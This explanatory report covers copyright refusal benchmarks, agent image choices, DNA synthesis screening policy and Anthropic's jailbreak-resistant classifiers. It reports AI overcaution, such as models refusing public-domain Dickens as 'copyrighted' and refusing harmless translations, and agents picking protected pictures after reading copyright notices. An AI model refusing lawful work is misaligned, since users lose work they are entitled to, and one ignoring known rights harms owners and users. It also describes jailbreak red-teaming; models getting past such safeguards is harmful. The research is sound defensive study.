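In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could distinguish copyrighted works from those in the public domain. They collected 50 copyrighted bestsellers and the lyrics of 100 popular songs, along with 100 books and 100 poems in the public domain. They either asked for a work by title or gave the model its first 50 words. The table shows the average refusal rates for the two kinds of request. An ideal model would refuse most requests for copyrighted works and few of the others.

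| Model | Protected books | Public-domain books | Protected lyrics | Public-domain poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 2.0% | 58.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.0% | 3.5% | 48.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 17.0% | 2.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for protected and public-domain books equally often. A Claude 3 model declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Charles Dickens published in 1859, saying it was "copyrighted material". Gemini 1.5 Pro refused public-domain works more often than protected ones. GPT-4o was best at distinguishing protected works from public-domain ones, but its refusals depended heavily on how the request was worded. Its 49% refusal rate for protected books is the average of 98% for one kind of request and zero for the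 other.

A model with a low refusal rate did not necessarily copy the book, because some of the smaller models probably hadn't memorised the text and wrote something else. The researchers also tried 76 known jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o still refused 91% of these requests for protected books, but the few that succeeded produced its longest copies.

Like Sassoon's poem, another 20 books were under copyright in some countries but not in others. When the researchers asked for these books by title, GPT-4o refused 80% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 5%. Liu and colleagues did not say which was better, because the right answer depends on the user's location. They suggested that AI companies restrict such works by country, as Netflix does with films.

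### Looking up a work's status

SHIELD also includes a remedy, which takes the question of legal status away from the model's memory:

1. A detector compares the request, and optionally the answer, with a collection of known works. It looks for runs of matching words and also uses titles and authors.
2. If it finds a work, a second program looks up the copyright status. It first checks Project Gutenberg, a free library of public-domain books. If the work isn't there, it asks an AI search engine and stores the answer for later.
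3. If the work is protected, the program gives the model examples of how to respond. The model should refuse to copy the text but still summarise the book or name its author.

With this addition, GPT-4o's refusal rate for protected books rose from 49% to 100%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0% to 92%, and Llama 3's from 5% to 95%. Checking requests before answering also cut Llama 3's average response time on protected books by more than half, because a refusal is shorter than a page of text.

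The researchers built the detector's collection from the protected works in their test, so these figures do not measure how the remedy would handle a book missing from that collection. The remedy also did not make a model that was already too cautious about Dickens any less cautious.

The look-up didn't account for differences between countries' copyright laws either. Project Gutenberg follows American law, and the search query gave a book's title and author but no country. A chatbot using this look-up could therefore treat "Everyone Sang" as out of copyright in the UK too.

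### Copyright notices inside images

Users also give models photographs and screenshots of text. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that can read images, using 50,000 pairs of requests and protected material. The material came from books, news articles, song lyrics and software documentation, and the requests were to repeat the text, extract parts of it, paraphrase it or translate it. The table gives refusal rates for four models when the material carried no copyright notice.

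| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.7% | 52.8% | 7.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.3% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.9% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

GPT-4o refused translation requests far more often than any other model. Ten of the other 11 refused less than 12% of them, and the remaining one refused 13.5%.

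A visible copyright notice made nine of the 12 models copy less, and a notice naming the owner generally worked better than "All rights reserved". When a specific notice was included as text with the material, Claude 3.7's average refusal rate rose from 6.7% to 28.2%, GPT-4o's from 61.7% to 72.6%, and Gemini 2.0's only from 0.6% to 3.6%.

Xu and colleagues counted all four tasks as potential infringement and treated summaries and comments as acceptable. They acknowledge that this is not a strict legal test. A tourist who photographs a newspaper article and asks for a translation does little harm to the publisher, and a refusal would inconvenience the tourist. GPT-4o's 95% could therefore include many refusals that a court would consider unnecessary.

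The researchers' remedy, CopyGuard, looks for a copyright notice in the image. If there is none, it searches the web for the source and its copyright status. It then warns the model about risky requests and suggests alternatives such as a summary. With CopyGuard, Gemini 2.0's average refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 61.6%. There were no refusals in a test of 80 requests about unprotected material, which is encouraging, but a test this small cannot rule out a true over-refusal rate of up to about 3.7%. CopyGuard also treats any material with a notice as protected, although publishers often print one in new editions of old books to cover an introduction or notes.

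OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all these models, so the rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. More recent evidence comes from tests of AI agents and image generators.

### Agents that choose pictures for a user

An agent that builds a website may infringe copyright by choosing the wrong photograph, even if it generates no protected material. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave agents 200 pictures to choose from. Half were public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service, and half were similar pictures from a commercial library. The agents had to pick one for a hiking website, for T-shirts and caps, or for a presentation to investors.

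The pictures had no watermarks, but an agent could open a file of details that included a copyright notice. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each combination 240 times. They also gave the tasks to 176 people without legal training. The table shows how often the chosen picture was protected, averaged over the three tasks.

| Who chose | No mention of copyright | Asked to respect copyright | Asked to hurry | Asked to hurry and not worry about rights |
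|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |

Without a reminder, even the best agents did only somewhat better than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A reminder helped a great deal, just as a system prompt reduced copying in Wei and colleagues' tests. It helped people even more, but the figures for people are rough because each combination of task and instruction had only about 15 participants.

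Surprisingly, the last column shows that all seven commercial models chose protected pictures less often when the user told them not to worry about copyright than when the user did not mention it. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may prompt a model to check. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did the opposite, perhaps because they followed the user's instruction more literally.

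The researchers examined 100 of the violations by three models. In about 45%, the agent never opened the file with the copyright notice. In another 25%, it read the notice and chose the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed that the user had already bought the rights to everything in the folder. That assumption has some basis, since companies do keep licensed photographs in project folders, but these choices still counted as violations in the test. Only about 10% came from putting the user's wishes ahead of the law.

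The agent could have avoided most of these failures by checking a record and acting on it, without difficult legal reasoning. When the researchers removed the notices, many models did worse, because a photograph of a mountain doesn't show who owns the photograph. The 11 models all date from December 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may check more often.

### Recognisable characters

Copyright can protect a fictional character as well as a particular picture of it. A new drawing of Spider-Man riding a bicycle may match no existing image and still be recognizable as Spider-Man. A perceptual hash would miss it, so a guardrail has to judge either the request or the resulting picture.

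Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 image generators in March 2026 for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026). They sent each one 1,809 requests for 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Trademark and publicity laws, rather than copyright, often govern logos and celebrities, but the technical problem is similar.

The three open-weight models refused no requests. Among the 11 commercial models, refusal rates ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Most of the 14 models produced a recognisable result for 30–45% of all requests.

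Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of requests that included a name, and most of the requests they did not refuse were for logos. Many users describe what they want without naming it, sometimes without realising that the description fits a famous character. On average, the generators refused 7–8% of these requests, and 27–28% of them produced a recognisable result. A list of forbidden names covers none of these requests, so it is important to check the finished picture too.

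That second check is difficult to build. Hoag and colleagues compared 14 vision models as detectors, and the best one classified only 67.7% of test images correctly. It tended to find characters, celebrities or logos where human reviewers had not, so the rates above are rough. The researchers work for Sony, which owns many characters and so has an interest in the subject.

Removing pictures of characters from the training data may not be enough to stop an image generator from reproducing those characters. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) examined CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image generator whose developers trained it only on openly licensed photographs. The model produced recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. A photographer can license a snapshot of somebody in a Spider-Man costume, but that licence doesn't include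 the rights to the character.

Whether a recognisable character is acceptable also depends on the service. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image guardrails, includes separate policies for a parody-friendly creative assistant, a stock photo library and a fan convention. The guardrail has to apply the policy for the service in question, so the same picture of Mickey Mouse could pass on one service and fail on another.

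### Refusing lawful requests or copying protected works

A developer has to decide how sure a model should be before it refuses. Let p be the chance that an answer would infringe copyright, a the cost of giving an infringing answer, and b the cost of refusing a lawful one. Refusing is the better choice when p × a is greater than (1 - p) × b, or:

refuse if p is greater than b / (a + b)

If an infringing answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse whenever the probability of infringement exceeds 10%. It would then refuse many requests that are probably lawful.

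Rights holders consider copying very harmful. Press publishers argue that chatbots take their articles without payment and that the summaries may replace the originals, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing the image generator Midjourney, and Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that they want to keep their claims that Midjourney intentionally promoted infringement. The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in September 2026.

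However, rights holders do not regard refusals as a complete answer. Hoag and colleagues call guardrails an important step but no substitute for licensing the training data. Music publishers who sued Anthropic in January 2026 complained that people use its models to write vast numbers of new songs that compete with theirs. People could still use a model this way even if it refused every request for existing lyrics.

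A needless refusal is usually a small loss for users, who can quickly find Dickens elsewhere. It matters more to a teacher preparing a class on old poems or a critic who needs an exact quotation, and Liu and colleagues warn that overprotection hinders research. Users can also be harmed when a model wrongly allows a use. For example, a small business that prints a photograph chosen by an agent on T-shirts may receive a legal claim from the copyright owner.

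Developers have a strong incentive to refuse too much, because they may have to pay for infringement but lose little from a needless refusal. According to *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), a European court held OpenAI fully responsible for protected works its system reproduced and rejected the argument that users were liable because of their prompts.

Better information about the work or the user can reduce both needless refusals and infringing answers, because it moves p closer to zero or one. For "Everyone Sang", the most useful information is the user's country, which a chatbot could ask for.

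## Screening DNA orders against lists of dangerous sequences

Companies that make DNA to order already ask customers who they are and what they plan to do with the product. They need to ask because many scientists have good reasons to buy DNA from dangerous organisms, and companies cannot tell these scientists from someone planning an attack by checking orders against a list of dangerous sequences.

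A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for chemical units called nucleotides. A laboratory sends the sequence to a manufacturer, which builds the molecule, a process called synthesis, and ships it back. Manufacturers also make RNA, a closely related molecule. DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids, and medical researchers and biotechnology companies use synthetic nucleic acids in much of their ordinary work.

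### Why the order is a checkpoint

A design for a dangerous molecule has no physical effect until someone makes the molecule. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says that someone has to synthesise and test designs produced with AI before anyone knows whether they have any practical use, or pose any danger, beyond what the model predicts. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an early report from a project led by Microsoft, describes synthesis as a choke point because it turns digital designs into physical instructions for making proteins.

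Screening is also useful against dangers that don't involve AI. According to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), published in the Federal Register (2023), people who want to do harm no longer need a natural sample of a dangerous organism, because they may be able to order its genetic material instead.

In 2002, researchers produced poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private companies then took the first steps to prevent misuse, and describes the American system as a series of reactions by companies and the government rather than a single plan. Many large DNA manufacturers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers.

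Screening works only if the order goes through someone who checks it. Some laboratories own benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on the premises, so a check on mail orders would miss what they produce. Scientists can also modify existing organisms without ordering a whole sequence.

### Checking the sequence and the customer

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the usual process, which has four main parts:

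1. A program compares the order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern.
2. If the match is close enough, the program flags the order.
3. An expert reviews the match and decides whether it is a real cause for concern.
4. The company checks the customer's identity, the legitimacy of their institution and whether their stated purpose is plausible.

The program compares proteins as well as DNA. Many genes are instructions for making a protein, and different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. Comparing the proteins can therefore reveal a resemblance that is less obvious from the DNA.

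Programs usually check an order in overlapping windows so that they can find a listed sequence within a longer harmless one. Copyright filters similarly cut a text into overlapping runs of words. An order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 801 windows of 200 nucleotides, or 951 windows of 50.

A framework that the US government issued in 2024 defined a sequence of concern by its closest match. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a sequence qualified if its "Best Match" was to an organism or toxin on certain federal control lists, unless an unregulated organism or toxin contained the identical sequence. The rule for each window is roughly:

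flag the window if its closest match in the whole database is a regulated organism or toxin

A DNA screening database needs sequences from harmless organisms as well as dangerous ones, because related organisms share many genes. Without the harmless sequences, the program would flag a lot of ordinary research on harmless relatives of dangerous bacteria. Photograph screening, by contrast, compares a new picture only with forbidden ones.

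False alarms come mainly from shared ancestry, and a longer window gives the program more evidence for telling related sequences apart. Coincidence causes far fewer, because there are about 10^30 possible sequences of 50 nucleotides and a random one would almost never be identical to a listed one.

### Why a correct match is usually innocent

The share of correct matches that are real violations, v, is practically 1 for known CSAM. For DNA it is probably close to zero, because people who order parts of dangerous viruses are usually developing vaccines, treatments or diagnostic tests. Suppose 1,000 customers place orders that correctly match a sequence of concern, and one of them intends harm. A company that refused all the orders would also turn away 999 legitimate researchers.

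The customer check is therefore essential to the decision, but *Beyond sequence similarity* points out that it does not replace sequence screening. A company that checked only customers would have no reason to look closely at an unusual order from somebody with a respectable employer, and would not notice if a customer ordered a dangerous sequence by accident.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, placed such an order in June 2025. It wanted the DNA to develop tests that detect mpox and related viruses, and the order included fragments from the smallpox virus. The manufacturer flagged these fragments and required further customer checks. NIST then placed the same order with other manufacturers.

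NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that nine of its twelve orders led to some follow-up before NIST received the DNA. The other three went through without questions. NIST gives three possible reasons: the company did not screen for sequences of concern, it screened the order and judged it safe, or it found a sequence of concern but recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Three out of twelve is therefore not a failure rate, because failing to screen would be a serious failure but filling an order for a recognised, legitimate customer would be sensible. The exercise also can't show how the companies would have treated the same order from a customer they didn't recognise.

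### How well companies recognise listed sequences

Since August 2025, NIST has run a monthly test of DNA manufacturers' screening. Each manufacturer receives 1,000 sequences and labels each one "flag" or "no flag". It should flag 200 of them and leave another 200 unflagged, and the remaining 600 do not count towards the score. Three partner organisations give out the test and send NIST the anonymised results.

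As of July 2026, the median sensitivity, which is another word for recall, was 96.75%. A typical manufacturer therefore missed six or seven of the 200 sequences of concern. The median accuracy was 97.88%. If one manufacturer had both median results, it would have wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless sequences:

accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2, so specificity = 2 × 0.9788 - 0.9675 = 0.990

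To pass, a manufacturer needs recall above 95% but accuracy above only 75%. A manufacturer that caught all 200 sequences of concern could wrongly flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. These thresholds are reasonable for a minimum standard, because a false alarm usually takes up an expert's time and delays a customer, while a missed sequence could be much more serious. But a manufacturer that only just passed would have many orders to review.

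These results are better evidence than anything published about CSAM classifiers, because every company takes the same test and NIST reports both kinds of error. They may still overstate how well the industry screens orders, because manufacturers know they are being tested and those with weak screening have less reason to take part.

### Similarity is a proxy for function

A sequence is dangerous because of what it does in a living thing, but screening programs mostly measure how closely it resembles a listed sequence. Resemblance is often a sign of danger, because proteins with very similar sequences tend to work in similar ways. However, some harmless sequences closely resemble listed ones, and some dangerous sequences do not.

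Even a dangerous bacterium has many genes for routine tasks, such as copying its DNA or digesting sugar. These genes cannot cause disease by themselves, but a program may flag them because they come from a regulated organism. *Beyond sequence similarity* calls such flags unnecessary, but considers missing a harmful sequence the more critical error. A program may miss a harmful sequence that has no significant similarity to anything on the list, perhaps because it comes from an unregulated organism.

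The same article compares screening to a medical test meant to rule out a disease. Ideally, a "no flag" result would mean that the sequence is safe, but in practice it means only that the sequence is not a known sequence of concern or a close variant of one.

The US government recognised this problem before the latest AI design tools appeared. The 2023 HHS guidance still recommended screening for regulated organisms and toxins, but said screening should expand to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity as information and methods improved. NIST is making a similar correction to its monthly test by removing sequences whose function turns out not to be a concern.

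### The Paraphrase Project

AI tools for protein design make the difference between sequence similarity and function more important. Biologists use them to create new proteins for medicine and industry, including versions of natural proteins with quite different sequences, much as a writer might paraphrase a text.

Researchers in Microsoft's Paraphrase Project worked with DNA manufacturers and developers of screening software to test whether the manufacturers' programs would recognise such versions of dangerous proteins, and to fix the programs if they did not. They published the main results in *Science* in October 2025 and restricted access to the project's data.

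In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested screening programs on more than 75,000 computer-generated variants of proteins of concern. Detection was uneven, and the programs missed thousands of variants. After the developers patched their software, the programs detected a mean of 97% of the variants that the researchers judged more likely to keep their original function.

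The researchers used computer predictions to judge whether the proteins would work. They did not make or test any of them, and making them would have been dangerous. The 97% is therefore recall on variants selected by those predictions, and nobody knows how many would work. If the predictions were poor, the selection would include many harmless variants and miss some harmful ones, so recall on the truly harmful variants could be higher or lower than 97%.

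It was still reasonable to concentrate on this group, because a variant too altered to work is not a threat and flagging it would only give reviewers more to do. A program tuned to catch every variant, working or not, would have to accept much weaker resemblances and would probably flag more ordinary research. However, the mean does not show whether the programs differed, and a customer's order may go through only one of them.

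### Laboratory tests with harmless proteins

NIST, Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience tested the predictions in a laboratory, using safe proteins in place of dangerous ones. The AI-generated versions had predicted structures similar to those of the original proteins, but did not necessarily keep the originals' function. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* concludes that the design models in common use in early 2024, when the study began, could not yet reliably rewrite the sequence of a given protein.

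This suggests that many of the variants in the Paraphrase Project would not have worked, so the number that went unflagged probably overstated the immediate danger. The danger may still have been serious, since a few working variants could matter more than thousands of failures. The results also come from models that are now nearly three years old.

NIST has since run much larger tests on enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. One study measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven AI models and found that performance differed between models. Another covered about 40,000 variants from the company Profluent and took just over two months from receiving the sequences to delivering the data. At that speed, laboratories could test new design models within months of their release, and screeners would not have to rely on findings from 2024.

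### Recognising short fragments

Short pieces of DNA are harder to identify than long ones because they contain less information. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and three nucleotides code for each one. A piece of 50 nucleotides therefore covers at most 16 complete amino acids, while a piece of 200 covers up to 66. If an AI tool has also changed the protein, a screening program has even less to recognise.

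*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four recently patched screening programs on fragments of AI-generated variants. Two of them robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. The other two performed better after their developers upgraded them.

This was a good result by the standard of the time, since the 2024 US framework specified windows of 200 nucleotides. It also shows that a shorter window is technically possible, which matters because American policy now requires screening from 50 nucleotides. Like the earlier study, this one measures whether programs recognise sequences, not whether the sequences would do anything.

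### The case for going beyond similarity

Horvitz concludes that the tested programs are effective, but that developers urgently need other approaches. The patched programs can recognise more heavily changed versions of known proteins, but they still depend on comparisons with known proteins. Better design tools may produce working proteins that resemble the originals less and less. NIST also warns that AI could be used to design entirely new sequences that current tools would not detect.

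*Beyond sequence similarity* argues for screening based on function, in which a program would estimate what an ordered sequence does. This could reduce both kinds of error by approving a routine gene that comes from a dangerous bacterium and flagging a harmful gene that is on no list.

Function is much harder to establish than similarity. Anyone can compare two strings of letters and get the same answer, but the laboratory tests showed that a protein can have the predicted structure and still not work. A function-based program would often have to rely on such predictions. It would also be a judgment-based guardrail, so a customer whose order it stopped would have no matching entry to look at.

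For now, the evidence supports keeping and improving similarity screening. The published tests show that it works well at stopping people from ordering known sequences without scrutiny, which is the easiest route to a dangerous molecule. The argument for function-based screening is strongest for sequences that similarity screening cannot identify at all.

### The US policy of November 2026

Until recently, American manufacturers could largely decide for themselves how to screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework (Executive Order 14292). The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

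The policy applies to organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another organisation. They will be allowed to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesisers only from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS will publish a list of these suppliers, in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.

To qualify, a supplier must send covered orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Manufacturers and outside vendors can meet the requirements jointly, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations.

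NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers could choose their own software, so two suppliers could reach different conclusions about the same order. A common list and algorithm should make results more consistent, though an error in either would affect every verified screener. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers for weaknesses by simulating attempts at misuse.

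The table shows the main changes, as described by the CITI Program, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | Mainly the supplier's own statement | Use of a NIST-verified screener |
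| Length screened | Windows of 200 nucleotides, with changes due in October 2026 | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |

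The rule on benchtop machines partly closes the gap in screening by moving the check into the laboratory. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

The policy links compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to control where their staff buy DNA.

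The requirements will come in gradually and take full effect in October 2027. NIST has a lot to do before then. At the start of October 2026, its published benchmark still consisted of 200-nucleotide sequences, and it was developing a version with 50-nucleotide sequences. Its duties under the policy also depend on available funding.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of *Science* magazine's reporting, includes reactions from American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy and expected it to make misuse harder. However, he criticised some of its wording as vague, objected to the exemption for sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides,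 and warned that biosafety officers would have far more work.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop synthesisers cover only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require them to, so laboratories can keep using machines without the new controls. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many measures. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural pandemics too.

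### Private buyers and the bills in Congress

The most important criticism is that the policy does not cover private buyers. A company, a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The policy says officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI notes that it includes no way to enforce this.

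The policy may still affect some private orders, because a supplier that sells to universities has to set up verified screening anyway and may find it simpler to screen everyone. Esvelt hopes this will happen. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have good reason to choose it. A rule tied to research funding therefore works best on the buyers least likely to cause concern.

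Gronvall also observed that the policy applies only within the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more optimistic about its effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American requirements. This market pressure would have less effect on foreign suppliers without American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening measures.

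Only Congress can require every American supplier to screen. NTI supports combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the Senate bill would require all suppliers that sell to customers in the United States to screen orders, and would set up audits and tests that simulate misuse.

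The House bill dates from 31 August 2026. PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), lists it as referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI is therefore aiming for a combined law early in the next Congress.

NTI wants that law to cover DNA manufacturers, resellers, and makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. The Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year, and NIST would test screeners on sequences including AI-designed ones. A law would be harder to reverse than the present policy, which a future president could change without Congress.

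Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter to Congress calling for it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. They have a commercial reason to do so, since companies that screen currently compete with companies that save money by not screening.

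AI companies would also benefit from a rule that mostly leaves the work to others. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design tools. The companies' interests do not make the proposal bad, but they are a reason to read the details carefully. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks. For example, established manufacturers might favour requirements they already meet and a new competitor could hardly afford.

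## Judging requests for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge

A DNA manufacturer sees an order only after the customer has decided what to make. Someone planning an attack may have asked a chatbot for help long before then. AI companies mostly handle such requests with judgment-based guardrails, because knowledge has no fixed form that they could put on a list.

### Why a list does not fit

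The same question can be worded in an almost unlimited number of ways. A question made of ten phrases, each with five possible wordings, has 5^10, or nearly 10 million, versions in English alone. A list of forbidden questions would miss almost all of them, just as a copyright filter misses a paraphrase. Instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous however they are worded. DNA orders are easier to check against a list because the customer has to send the manufacturer a specific sequence.

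A list of forbidden topics would cover more wordings but would block much legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

A complete list would also be dangerous. To separate harmful details from textbook biology, it would have to identify exactly which details matter, so anyone who obtained it could use it as a guide. Sharing only hashes, as NCMEC does with abuse images, would not help much because rewording a passage changes its hash.

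Researchers who test chatbots already face this problem. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 biology requests that any well-designed model should refuse. They published only hashes of the requests. An approved researcher can use the hashes to confirm that a copy is genuine, but they would not match a reworded request. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) published two of the 107 test tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* and restricted access to the full set.

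Lists of dangerous substances help. The Chemical Weapons Convention has public schedules of controlled chemicals, and Anthropic has used them to define what its classifiers should block. But the schedules only identify chemicals, so a guardrail still has to judge whether a question about one concerns the history of a war, the treatment of a poisoned patient or how to make the chemical.

### From written rules to a classifier

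Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a document that describes permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language, which the company calls a constitution. In one of its examples, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company turns such rules into a working check:

1. Staff write the categories. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.
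2. A language model without refusal training writes questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs remove accidental refusals and vary the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and imitating known jailbreaks.
4. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples, together with a pool of harmless questions and answers.

As with CSAM classifiers, harmless examples matter. Sharma and colleagues consider a description of permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal. People can also read the written rules to see what the classifier is meant to block, although it may not have learned them perfectly.

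The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's input before the model answered. The other checked the answer while the model was writing it, and after each token estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful:

stop the answer at token t if p(harmful, given tokens 1 to t) is above the threshold

Users can read an answer as it appears, but the system can't take back text it has already shown. In a simulation with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped 117 answers, or about 1.2%, only after they had revealed harmful information.

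### The results of 2025

Anthropic mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that reliably get detailed answers to most questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a strategy that works for nearly every step would help an attacker much more than one leaked answer.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single method that got the model to answer all ten, even with half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it too strict to release.

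A second version was much more practical. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

The 86% is high partly because the researchers had discarded attacks that failed even against a model with no safety training. It does not describe ordinary users' attempts. The increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points is also uncertain, because it amounts to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled and was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

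In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system designed to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By the end, 339 people had spent roughly 3,700 hours on the task.

Anthropic pointed out that an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to successful attacks. Both points are fair, but the demonstration showed that a fixed classifier may not last long against hundreds of determined people.

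### Reading the question and the answer together

The 2025 design judged questions and answers separately, but some exchanges were recognisably harmful only when the two were read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Testers found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair.

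To reduce the cost, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a stronger one. The cheaper classifier could be oversensitive without annoying users because it refused nothing by itself. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cascade cut the cost to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

The final version uses a linear probe as the first stage. While a language model processes text, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

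p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

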